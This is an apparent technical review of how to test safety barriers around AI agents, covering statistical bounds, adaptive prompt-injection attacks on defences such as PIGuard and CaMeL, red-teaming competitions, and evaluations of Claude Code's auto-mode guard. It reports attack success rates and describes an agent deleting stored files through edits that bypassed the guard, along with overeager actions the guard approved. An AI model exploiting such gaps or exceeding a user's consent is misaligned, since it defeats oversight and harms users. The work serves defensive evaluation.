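| Correlation *ρ* | Independent cases that 60 × 5 runs are worth | Bound if no run fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 3.0% |
| 1 | 60 | 4.9% |

A rule-based barrier always gives the same verdict on the same input, so the correlation between repeated verdicts, *ρ*, is 1, and the tester learns nothing new from replaying an action. Guard models vary more. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) had three language models judge 150 cases five times each, and notes that repeated calls can differ even at temperature 0, which removes deliberate randomness from a model's output. But they may not differ much. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), models judged each item in a benchmark ten times, with correlations between 0.50 and 0.93. The ten judgments were only as informative as 1.07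 to 1.81 independent ones. More repetition would hardly have helped, because repeated judgments of one item can never be more informative than 1/*ρ* independent ones.

Whole agents are less consistent. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran two search-equipped models up to 64 times per question on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning and tools. The correlations ranged from 0.30 to 0.77. They favor a high correlation because it means the agent behaves predictably, but it also means that repeated runs add less information. These figures concern right and wrong answers, so applying them to barriers is a guess. Zhu and colleagues ran two network isolation tasks ten times each for every product and setting. If the correlation were only 0.30, those 20 runs would give about as much information as five independent ones.

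For a fixed number of runs, adding scenarios is better than adding repetitions. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that, when results vary much more between questions than between repeated runs of the same question, 100 questions run four times each give a standard error 68% lower than ten questions run 40 times each. However, their recommended formula for error bars divides by the total number of runs, as though all were independent, so the error bars are too narrow for predicting results on new questions.

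Small correlations matter too when there are many repetitions. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), a study of errors in agents' stored notes, ran 36 items ten times each and measured a correlation of 0.077 between runs of the same item. That correlation reduced the 360 runs to the equivalent of 213 independent ones and raised the number of runs needed per group for a planned comparison from 97 to 164.

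If every run passes, a tester cannot measure *ρ*, because the results do not vary. Resampling whole scenarios does not help, since every resample also contains zero misses. The safest choice is to count scenarios rather than runs, which assumes that *ρ* is 1. A tester who wants to count repeated runs as additional evidence needs evidence about *ρ* from a similar test in which some runs failed.

Different scenarios can also be too alike to count as independent cases. Kekatos and colleagues' barrier missed no attacks in 400 generated scenarios, but the generator only varied the details of seven attack families. If all 400 attacks had been independent, the bound would be 0.7%. If the barrier treats every attack in a family alike, there are at most seven independent cases, and the bound is 35%. The right bound is probably somewhere in between, but the paper's results do not show where.

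*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tests a barrier for agents that manage computer networks. The barrier allows a change to a device's configuration only if a separate approval record matches the tool, the device and the change. No unsafe action got through in 240 attack runs, and the paper gives a Wilson upper limit of 1.58% on the failure rate. Few barrier studies report an interval with a clean result. But the 240 runs came from 80 scenarios, each tried with three models, and counting scenarios instead of runs raises the limit to 4.6%. The models also proposed an unsafe action in only 198 of the 240 runs, so the barrier had nothing to stop in the other 42.

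Neither limit describes this barrier well, because Shayoni and colleagues assumed that attackers could not alter the approval record. Under that assumption, no attack could supply a valid approval, so a correctly coded barrier would have refused every unapproved change, however many attackers tried. In that respect 1.58% is too pessimistic, and a short proof would have been better evidence. The figure also doesn't measure how the barrier handles forged approvals, since none of the 240 runs contained one.

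### Cases that could not have failed

A case counts towards the bound only if the barrier could have failed it and the tester would have noticed the failure. *OpenAgentSafety* (2025) used a language model as a judge, which classified 35% to 49% of tasks as breaking down before the agent could do any harm, for example because it could not log in to a website. If a 300-task suite lost cases at those rates, 153 to 195 would remain, and if the barrier passed all of them, the bound would be 1.5% to 1.9%.

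A model can also appear safe because its output is broken. At one attack level, the small model in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* never obeyed the planted instruction in 24 runs. If all 24 runs counted, the upper bound on its rate of obeying would be 12%. But only 58% of the outputs at that level were readable as tool calls, and if 14 of the 24 runs were readable, the bound would be 19%. The paper warns against treating the near-zero rate as robustness. *PACE* (2026), which tests a barrier for tool-using agents, reports technical failures separately and removes a result from its main table if they exceed 5%.

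Medical reviewers face the same problem when a drug trial reports no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to check how thoroughly the researchers looked. If an oracle detects only half of the misses, a clean run of 300 cases supports an upper bound of about 2% on the miss rate, not 1%. The weakest judge in Im's customer-service study approved 10 of 11 forbidden database changes. With an oracle that poor, 300 passes would be consistent with a miss rate of about 11%.

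### Kinds of failure that nobody has seen

When a test finds misses, the developer usually fixes them and wants to know how many other kinds of miss remain. A method that I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, gives a rough answer. It assumes that if many kinds of miss have appeared only once, there are probably others that have not appeared yet.

Suppose a barrier misses 20 of 400 dangerous actions, and the tester sorts the misses by cause.

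| Cause of the miss | Times seen |
|---|---|
| Path outside the project folder | 8 |
| Link to another location | 5 |
| Background process | 3 |
| Blind-copy recipient | 1 |
| Scheduled job | 1 |
| Shared calendar | 1 |
| Renamed backup | 1 |

Four of the 20 misses have a cause that no other miss shares, so the Good-Turing estimate is that 20% of future misses (4/20) will have a cause that is not in the table. The barrier's overall miss rate is 5%, so even if the developer fixes all seven causes, about 1% of dangerous actions (20% of 5%) will still get through. If every cause had appeared several times, the estimate would be zero, and the developer could be more confident that the test had found the common causes.

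The estimate is rough because it depends on only four misses and on how the tester groups them. A tester who put blind copies and shared calendars in one group, "unchecked recipients", would count two single misses instead of four and halve the estimate. The tester should therefore decide how to group failures before seeing them. After a clean run the formula becomes 0/0, so it gives no estimate for unseen kinds of failure. It also cannot account for kinds that the source of the cases never produces, such as the eight uncovered hazard types in the earlier example.

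### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

Engineers who certify aircraft and nuclear plants ran into these limits decades ago, with much stricter targets. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a requirement that flight software have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Software that just met this requirement would fail about once in 10 billion hours, so a tester running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

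Fixing faults as they appear does not solve the problem. Butler and Finelli took data from a program whose chance of failing on each input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as its developers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. The last bug would be so rare that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why finding and fixing faults improves software more slowly over time. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them helps less. In their data from a military control system, the average time between failures was 289 time units after 40 failures, and testing had taken 22 times that long. After 130 failures the average was 1,054, and testing had taken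 70 times that long. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and they see no way to gain confidence that it hasn't except to run the software for a long time afterwards. Likewise, once someone changes a barrier, its earlier clean results are weaker evidence.

They also calculated that if an observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees software run for *t* hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is only 50%. By the same reasoning, a barrier that passes 300 test cases without a miss has about a 50% chance of missing at least one of the next 300 dangerous attempts.

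A tester who combines two barriers can support a claim with far fewer cases than these numbers require, but only if the barriers' misses are independent. If a rule-based barrier and a guard model each miss 1% of dangerous actions independently, together they will miss 0.01%, and a few hundred cases for each could support a claim of 1 in 10,000. Butler and Finelli show that this reasoning depends almost entirely on the assumption of independence. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 separately written versions of a program processed a million inputs, and different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that some inputs are harder than others, so one version's failure makes another's more likely. Similarly, a guard model may miss the same dangerous action that a rule's author thought was harmless. Without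 independence, the combined miss rate could be anywhere from 0% to 1%, and a tester would have to measure it on the combined system.

Testers can run many cases on a barrier more easily than on flight software. Butler and Finelli calculated that testing becomes feasible for systems that receive few inputs and that testers can run much faster than real time. A barrier may receive dangerous actions only occasionally in use, but testers can run it on thousands of recorded ones in a day. Running 30,000 cases therefore need not take long, but writing that many independent cases and labelling them correctly is much harder.

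Some regulators and standards bodies accept that testing has limits. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety systems, recommends statistical testing with the caveat that it can hardly demonstrate very high reliability. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidance for British nuclear plants under which designers could never assume that safety software had a failure rate lower than one in 10,000 demands. Designers had to keep the plant safe in other ways. For an agent, that might mean keeping backups it cannot reach, so that a deletion the barrier misses does no lasting damage.

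### What prior evidence can add

A tester rarely knows nothing about a barrier before testing it. Someone may have proved that its checker implements the specification, or its design may have worked well elsewhere. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, show how to include such evidence without assuming too much. They ask the assessor for only two numbers, an ambitious target, *ε*, and the probability, *θ*, that the system already meets it. Many priors fit these numbers, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest final confidence. After *n* clean trials, the confidence that the failure rate is no higher than *p* is at least

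*θ*(1 − *ε*)^*n* / (*θ*(1 − *ε*)^*n* + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)^*n*)

Their example is showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. The classical method requires 275 million miles without a death. An assessor who is 90% sure beforehand that the cars are 100 times safer than people needs 69 million, but one who is 10% sure needs 476 million. The same formula gives more manageable numbers for a barrier. Suppose the tester wants 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 1%, and the ambitious target is 0.01%.

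| Confidence before testing that the barrier meets the 0.01% target | Clean cases needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 517 |
| 50% | 296 |
| 90% | 76 |

Without a prior, the rule for clean runs requires 299 cases, so good evidence from elsewhere can save most of the testing. The saving depends on having evidence to justify the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest simple backup safety systems that engineers can verify as a source of that evidence. A proved rule-based barrier is comparable if someone has also checked the list of routes and the data labels. A developer's tests of a barrier against its own rules would not justify 90%. Even with a justified prior, no number of clean cases can support a claim below 0.01%, because the assessor stated no belief about lower rates.

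A developer's track record adds less than one might expect. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for an observer who had no earlier opinion of a method: if it has succeeded in all *n* of its past uses, its chance of succeeding next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After five successes, that is 6/7, or 86%. They also warn that a short test cannot support a much larger claim. An observer who tests a system for a thousand hours essentially has to believe beforehand that it will typically run for a million hours in order to conclude that it will.

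Even priors meant to express ignorance can lead to conflicting conclusions when nothing has failed, as *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* points out. After 300 cases without a failure, a uniform prior gives a 95% upper limit of 1.0% on the failure rate, while the Jeffreys prior, another common choice, gives 0.6%. A tester who uses a prior should therefore publish it, along with the result under at least one alternative.

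Evidence can also accumulate during use. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method for expanding the use of self-driving cars in stages, as safe operation builds confidence. A company could similarly let an agent make only reversible changes at first. This works only if someone checks what the barrier allowed, because any unsafe action it missed would otherwise count as safe operation.

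### What a small suite does well

A few dozen cases are enough to expose a bad barrier. If the miss rate is 30%, ten randomly chosen dangerous actions have a 97% chance of revealing at least one miss. Yang and colleagues found that Codex's guard model approved 78 of 84 out-of-scope actions. If those actions were independent, the 95% Wilson interval for the approval rate is 85% to 97%. More cases would narrow that range, but these are enough to conclude that the guard was failing on actions of this kind.

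Small suites are also good for regression testing, since a single command that the barrier used to block and now allows shows that something has changed.

The third good use is comparing two barriers on the same cases. Suppose barrier A misses 12 of 300 cases and barrier B misses 21. If the testers used different cases for each barrier, the difference could easily be chance (*p* ≈ 0.11). If they used the same cases and both barriers missed the same 11, then A alone missed one case and B alone missed ten. If the barriers were equally good, each of these 11 disagreements would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 10 to 1 would occur only about 1.2% of the time. This calculation, called McNemar's test, works well with small suites because it ignores the cases that both barriers caught or both missed.

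A paired comparison of two barriers requires testing both on the same cases. *PACE* compares barriers using the same cases, target version and model settings. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* uses paired comparisons for variants tested on the same cases, but not for its language models, which judged a different sample. A significant difference shows only which barrier did better on those cases. Both barriers may have an unacceptable miss rate, and the one that did worse may be better at hazards the suite left out.

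### Whether the cases represent real use

Every bound and interval above assumes that the tester drew the cases at random from the situations that matter. If the cases come from other situations, a larger suite only gives a more precise estimate of the miss rate in those situations. In the earlier example of a barrier whose rules covered 12 of 20 hazard types, the 300 clean cases give an upper bound of 1.0% on the miss rate, although the rate in use was 30%.

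Almost no test suite for agent barriers is a random sample. People write the cases, or a language model generates them, and nobody knows how often each situation occurs. Random sampling from real traffic would be better, but dangerous actions are rare. If 7 in every 10,000 actions were dangerous, a tester would need about 430,000 actions to find 300 dangerous ones, and would have to recognise the dangerous ones that the barrier had allowed. It takes less work to estimate from logs and incident reports how common each hazard type is, test each type separately and weight the results by those estimates.

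Separate results for each type also show how little evidence there is for each one. If a suite has 25 cases for each of 12 types and the barrier passes them all, the upper bound on the failure rate for any one type is 11%. Bowyer and colleagues similarly advise analysing the subtasks of large benchmarks separately, because their questions do not come from a single population. A company whose agents mostly handle payments should look at the 25 payment cases and largely ignore the total of 300.

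Even a properly random sample represents only the setting it came from. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. Similarly, an agent that works on a hobby project will propose different dangerous actions from one that manages a hospital's records, so a barrier's miss rate measured on the first may be wrong for the second. The measured rate no longer applies when an attacker chooses the cases, because an attacker who finds the 1% of actions that the barrier misses can use them every time.

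## Do the results hold when the attacker adapts?

A test suite estimates how often the barrier misses an attack on average, but an attacker needs only one attack that works and can keep looking for it. Suppose there are 1,000 ways to word a planted instruction and the barrier misses ten of them. A random sample will put the miss rate at about 1%. An attacker who tries the wordings in random order will find one of the ten after about 90 tries on average, and sooner if the refusals reveal what the barrier looks for. For this attacker, the miss rate is a rough guide to how long the search will take.

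### Repeated attempts

If an attacker makes *k* independent tries, each with a chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, the same formula as for at least one miss.

In practice, an attacker's attempts are rarely independent of each other. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks. The attacks came from an automated adaptive attacker built by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security.

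| Tries | Measured success | If all tries were independent | If 63% of scenarios are open to attack, at 7.5% per try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% | 63% |

Assuming that tries are independent gives a fairly good prediction for ten tries but one that is far off for 100. The last column is based on the assumption that the attacker can eventually succeed in 63% of scenarios and never in the rest. Its two numbers are fitted to the data, and other mixtures would fit too, but it shows that success can level off because the scenarios that remain after many failures are mostly the hard ones. An attacker who learns from each failure, by contrast, does better than the independence assumption predicts.

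The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a similar pattern. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first released in January 2025, describes five attacks on an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The average success rate rose from 57% with one try at each attack to 80% with 25. If every attack had a 57% chance of working on each independent try, at least one of the 25 tries would almost always have succeeded. But if four of the attacks worked 71% of the time and the fifth never did, the averages would be 57% and 80%. Testers therefore can't predict how often a persistent attacker will succeed from a single average. They need to repeat the attempts and report the results for each attack separately.

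### How far results move

In a static test, the attacks are fixed before the tester examines the barrier, while in an adaptive test the attacker sees how the barrier or the agent responds and revises the attempt. CAISI's post includes an early independent comparison of the two, using AgentDojo. Its staff and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks on a random subset of the tasks in one of the benchmark's four environments, then measured them on held-out tasks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%. The held-out tasks matter because an attack tuned to a handful of tasks might have failed on others. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments. CAISI was testing the model's own resistance, with no separate barrier, so the result shows how much a benchmark score can change but not how well a barrier would have performed.

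*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on five models. Some of the ten only add warnings or markings to the agent's prompt, so they are not barriers in the sense used here. For six rounds, a language model proposed an attack, received a count of its successes, and proposed another. It was not told which defence was in place. The table gives attack success on 389 AgentDojo cases with GPT-4o-mini as the agent, and the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when not under attack.

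| Defence | What it does | Static | Adaptive | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| Reminder | Adds a warning | 39.3% | 40.4% | 68.4% |
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text | 51.7% | 46.8% | 59.6% |
| PromptGuard | Filters what the agent reads | 54.2% | 49.4% | 63.2% |
| PIGuard | Filters what the agent reads | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| ProtectAI | Filters what the agent reads | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
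| DataFilter | Filters what the agent reads | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| Progent | Limits tool calls | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| DRIFT | Limits tool calls | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| CaMeL | Limits tool calls | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |
| ROPE | Limits tool calls | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |

The attack success rate changed most for PIGuard, a classifier that removes suspicious sentences. No static attack succeeded in 389 cases, so the rule for clean runs gives an upper bound of 0.8% on the success rate. Adaptive attacks succeeded 28.0% of the time. Their rate can exceed the bound because the bound covers only more attacks of the same kind as the static ones.

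In several rows, the adaptive rate is lower than the static one. Ma and colleagues required the search to produce a new attack, even where an existing one worked better. A real attacker would use whichever attack worked better, so the higher rate is the better guide to the risk.

The results also depend on the agent. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the adaptive search succeeded only 0.8% of the time against PIGuard, but the same search succeeded just 1.8% of the time with no defence, so there were few successful attacks for PIGuard to stop. With DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a stronger model, the success rate against PIGuard rose from 0.0% to 8.2% when the attacker adapted.

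The results also depend on the user's request. With GPT-4o-mini and PIGuard, adaptive attacks succeeded in 17.3% of cases where the user had specified the whole task, and in 54.2% where the user had told the agent to do whatever a document or web page asked. The second figure comes from only 24 cases, built on four user tasks. But it makes sense that the rate would be higher, since an agent with open-ended instructions has more reason to act on what it reads.

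Two of the AutoDojo researchers had helped develop PIGuard and DRIFT, so they had no obvious reason to make PIGuard look bad, which makes the PIGuard result more credible. Four had worked on ROPE, so its low figures need the same caution as any developer's test of their own product. Ma and colleagues report no confidence intervals and say they treat only large gaps as findings.

In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap for seven defences. They ran several static attacks and six adaptive methods against each defence, and kept the most successful attack of each type. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the average attack success rate across defences was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50.0% of the time against some of the defences that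 did best in the static tests.

Part of this gap may come from the choice of test cases rather than from adaptation. The static rates come from 420 cases, while the adaptive ones come from 40 that the researchers call a "vulnerable subset", because running every adaptive method on all 420 would have cost too much. If those 40 were easier to attack, static attacks would have done better on them too. With only 40 cases, the rates are also imprecise, and one of 50.0% has a 95% Wilson interval of 35% to 65%. He and colleagues were also introducing their own defence, for which they report average adaptive rates of 2.9% and 3.8% on two models.

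The best-known study of this kind is *The Attacker Moves Second*. Narisetty and colleagues report that adaptive attackers in the study succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve published defences tested, and that none of these defences enforced rules from outside the model.

### When an adaptive attack fails

A failed attack can mean that the barrier is strong or that the attack is weak. This question arises in *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026), which tests a method that trains a model to ignore planted instructions. With one model, the method reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's static attacks from 39.5% to 1.0%. The researchers then tried PISmith, a program that learns to write better attacks from the ones that succeed. For most combinations of model and defence, none of its attacks succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from.

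They limited their claims to static attacks rather than report a success rate close to zero, writing that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness." They were right, because a search that never gets feedback doesn't adapt and is just a static test with poor attacks. Results also depend on how much effort goes into the attack. When Ma and colleagues gave PISmith the full training budget that its developers recommend, it did substantially better than on the smaller budget they had used to compare attack methods.

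When attacks fail, a tester can check whether the barrier stopped them by running the same attacks with the barrier off. In *PromptArmor*, Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) did this for a guard model of the same name, which removes planted instructions before the agent reads them. They ran a search program called AgentVigil against agents protected by PromptArmor and kept its five best attacks. At least one of the five worked in 37% of cases on unprotected agents, but in only 0.34% on protected ones.

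This is better evidence than a search that found nothing, but it covers one adaptive method, and PromptArmor's developers ran the test. When AgentVigil searched against unprotected agents, its attacks worked on them in 70% of cases, so adapting to PromptArmor made the attacks about half as effective. A better search might have reduced that loss. AutoDojo's search did better than AgentVigil's against most defences in Ma and colleagues' comparison, although the comparison gave AgentVigil less than its usual budget.

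### Barriers outside the model

Barriers that act outside the model may not fail in the same way. A classifier has to detect a planted instruction, so an attacker can look for wording that it misses. A fixed check on tool calls does not depend on the wording, so the attacker has to reach the goal through calls that the policy allows or find a route that the check does not cover.

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues reviewed such "out-of-band" defences, including CaMeL and Progent. Most published evidence came from static benchmarks. Some developers had attacked their own systems, but nobody had assembled independent adaptive tests across systems, models and kinds of attack. The reviewers work for LaunchSafe, whose security products use this type of defence.

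Narisetty and colleagues also ran a small test of Progent, in which a language model writes rules for each task and a program enforces them. Attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent, 4.2% with it, and 2.6% when they designed an attack to mislead the model that writes the rules. The adapted attack did worse than the standard one, so it was probably weak, a possibility they acknowledge. The test used only eight user tasks in each of three environments, and in one environment no attack succeeded even without Progent. They ran everything three times and the averages barely changed, but the tasks were the same each time.

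AutoDojo appeared later and fills part of the gap. Across five models, adaptive attacks succeeded against CaMeL in at most 1.8% of cases and against Progent in at most 7.7%. DRIFT, which uses a language model to judge the agent's steps as it works, did slightly worse under adaptive attack than under static attack on all five models. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, the attack success rate rose from 3.9% to 9.0%. The differences are small, but they fit the idea that attackers gain most where a model makes the decision.

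*Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) supports the same conclusion. The researchers tested their own design, an agent that can produce only actions permitted by a policy chosen before the agent reads any untrusted text. Adaptive attacks never succeeded when the researchers supplied the correct policy. When a language model selected the policy, attacks succeeded in about 10% of banking scenarios and in none of the other three environments.

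An agent can also have a low attack rate because it gets little done. CaMeL had the lowest task completion in the table above. On AgentDyn, a second benchmark with more open-ended tasks, agents with Progent completed fewer than 7% of ordinary tasks on both models tested, compared with 47% and 37% without a defence.

The evidence so far suggests that fixed checks hold up better than classifiers when an attacker rewords an injection. There is much less evidence about an attacker who studies the policy and looks for ways to do harm using only permitted actions, which Narisetty and colleagues name as the next thing to test. The only feedback AutoDojo's search received was whether an attack had worked, so it was not designed to find a missing route or a wrong label.

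### Public competitions as evidence

A competition brings in attackers whom neither the developer nor the tester has chosen. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a competition with a $40,000 prize pool, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded. An attack usually counted as a success only if it caused a harmful action and left no sign of it in the agent's final answer. Participants succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

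The success rate per attempt understates what a determined group can do. Although 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 worked, participants succeeded at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios, or 35%. They succeeded at least once in all 37 against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

For every model, successes grew roughly in line with attempts. If participants had been using up a limited stock of weaknesses, the growth should have slowed. However, the organisers removed only exact duplicates, so the count includes near-copies of attacks that had already worked. One group of 63 successful attacks differed from one another only slightly. The steady growth therefore shows that participants could keep succeeding, but not that they kept finding new weaknesses.

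The organisers also reran a selection of the successful attacks on all the models. Those that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the others. None of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, succeeded on Claude Opus 4.5. A static suite of attacks collected from weak systems will therefore make a strong system look safer than it is. Some attacks failed when rerun on the same model, so one success does not show that an attack is reliable.

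CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that competitions help fill the gap left by static benchmarks, because real adversaries keep changing their methods. But the success rates do not estimate risk in everyday use. Participants could see the conversation and the exact action they had to cause, which few real attackers could. They also chose which models and scenarios to attack, and a few skilled people achieved a large share of the successes. The competition tested models, not the barriers a product might add around them, and several companies whose models were tested helped sponsor and analyse it.

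### What to report about the attacker

In an adaptive test, the attacker writes the cases as the test runs, so the tester can't fix them in advance. The tester can still set the budget, the oracle and the stopping rule beforehand, and publish them with the result.

The report should state what the attacker knew. AutoDojo's search had information only on the general families of defence. The attacker assumed by He and colleagues knew everything about the defence except its secret credentials. More information does not guarantee a stronger attack. When Ma and colleagues also gave their search program PIGuard's internal scores and the reason for each failure, the program's success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. A low success rate from a well-informed attacker may therefore still reflect a poor search.

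The number of queries is also worth reporting, preferably with the success rate at several points during the search. Against PIGuard, AutoDojo reached a success rate of 26.0% after two rounds, 28.0% after six and 30.8% after twelve. Most of the successes came in the first two rounds, but the rate was still rising slowly when the search ended, and the six-round figure alone would show neither.

The attacker's effort includes the skill and hours of any people involved, the model that wrote the attacks and the computing budget. Replacing AutoDojo's search model with either of two others changed its success rate against PIGuard by about three points at most, so the result doesn't depend on one particular model. Readers can't compare one test with another if the report says only that "experts" tried for "an extended period".

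The meaning of the success rate depends on when attackers stop. If they stop at the first success in each scenario, the natural measure is the share of scenarios they broke within a given number of tries. If they continue, they can raise the success rate per attempt by repeating an attack that works, or lower it by experimenting. A developer can make a weak barrier look strong by ending the test after a week with few or no successful attacks, or by patching the barrier halfway through and counting only the later attempts.

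## What did different testers find when they examined the same barrier?

Between March and October 2026, Anthropic, several academic groups and two outside evaluators tested auto mode, the setting in which a guard model approves Claude Code's actions in place of the user. Their published miss rates range from 5.7% to 81%, mostly because the testers chose different cases. The barrier also changed during those months, and some of the lowest rates depend more on the agent's model than on the barrier.

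### How auto mode decides

The design that Anthropic published in March 2026 sorts every action into three tiers. Tier 1 contains tools that cannot change anything, such as file search, and actions that the user's rules allow. These run without review. Auto mode ignores any user rule broad enough to permit almost everything, such as one that allows every Python script, because the most dangerous commands would otherwise skip review. Tier 2 contains edits to files inside the project folder, which also run without review because developers can inspect and undo them through version control. The guard model reviews everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, which makes up Tier 3.

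The guard, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the time, works in two stages. In the first, the model gives a yes-or-no verdict without reasoning and is instructed to block when in doubt. If the verdict is to block, the model rereads the same material, reasons step by step and gives a final verdict. This second stage reduces false alarms, but because it never reviews approvals, it cannot correct the first stage's misses and may add more by overturning correct blocks.

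The guard sees neither tool outputs nor the agent's own explanations. Anthropic withholds the explanations so that the agent cannot talk the guard into a bad decision. A separate classifier, which Anthropic calls a probe, scans tool outputs for planted instructions and warns the agent when it finds something suspicious. When the guard blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to the user.

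### Anthropic's first results

Anthropic tested the guard on three sets of actions.

| | False alarms on 10,000 real tool calls | Misses on 52 real overeager actions | Misses on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Anthropic calls the guard's 17% miss rate "the honest number" because it comes from overeager actions that agents really attempted. The guard missed nine of the 52 actions, and the 95% Wilson interval for the miss rate runs from about 9% to 30%.

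The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The set excludes actions that nobody noticed, which may be the hardest to catch. Anthropic also used the set during development, both to tune the first stage and to compare options for what the guard should read. The 17% may therefore be somewhat too low for new actions of the same kind, although heavy tuning to the test would probably have produced a better score.

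In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the guard had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. In one case, a user asked the agent to clean up a pull request (a proposed set of code changes), and the guard treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried to fix the problem by rewording the guard's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

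At this false-alarm rate, the guard would wrongly block about 40 of every 10,000 harmless calls. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, most blocks would be mistakes, because in 10,000 actions the guard would correctly block about eight of the ten dangerous ones and wrongly block about 40 harmless ones. Anthropic reports that a wrongful block usually leads only to a retry, because the agent finds another way to do the work.

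### A test built from ambiguous requests

In April, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) published *Measuring the Permission Gate*, which they describe as the first independent evaluation of auto mode. They wrote 128 requests for four kinds of maintenance work: cancelling jobs on a computing cluster, deleting old branches, restarting services and deleting stored files. Each kind had 32 versions, which varied in how explicit the request was, how many items it covered and whether it concerned a development or a production system. One request was to "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" on a cluster with similarly named jobs that the agent had to leave alone.

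The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that changed something. The researchers checked each action's targets against a list of what the request permitted.

| Actions | Dangerous | Missed | Miss rate | Harmless | Blocked | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 142 | 115 | 81.0% | 111 | 22 | 19.8% |
| 160 that reached the guard | 91 | 64 | 70.3% | 69 | 22 | 31.9% |
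| 93 file edits that skipped the guard | 51 | 51 | 100% | 42 | 0 | 0% |

The 95% interval for the 81.0% is 74% to 87%. Ji and colleagues calculated it by resampling whole requests, because actions within a session resemble one another.

The file edits are a failure of complete mediation. The test environment kept its lists of jobs and stored files in the project folder. When the agent could not find the usual command for deleting a stored file, it edited the list instead, and auto mode treats such an edit as routine coding. This accounted for 49 of the 78 misses in the file-deletion tasks. The agent used the tool that was available and was not trying to evade the guard.

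The test probably overstates how often this matters, because with an ordinary storage service, removing a line from a local list would not delete the stored file. But some teams control live systems through files in a project folder, and in those cases the argument that developers can review the edit later is much weaker. The exemption seems to have stayed in place, since *Shall We Approve?* still describes it in October.

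File edits explain only a small part of the gap between Anthropic's result and this one. Without them the miss rate is 70.3%, still 53 percentage points above Anthropic's 17%. The rest of the gap comes mainly from the workload. Anthropic collected actions from ordinary work that someone had thought dangerous. Ji and colleagues put permitted and forbidden targets side by side, often with names that differ by a letter or two. Their requests test a weakness Anthropic had already found in how the guard judges the extent of a user's consent. The guard also cannot check who owns a job, because it does not receive tool outputs.

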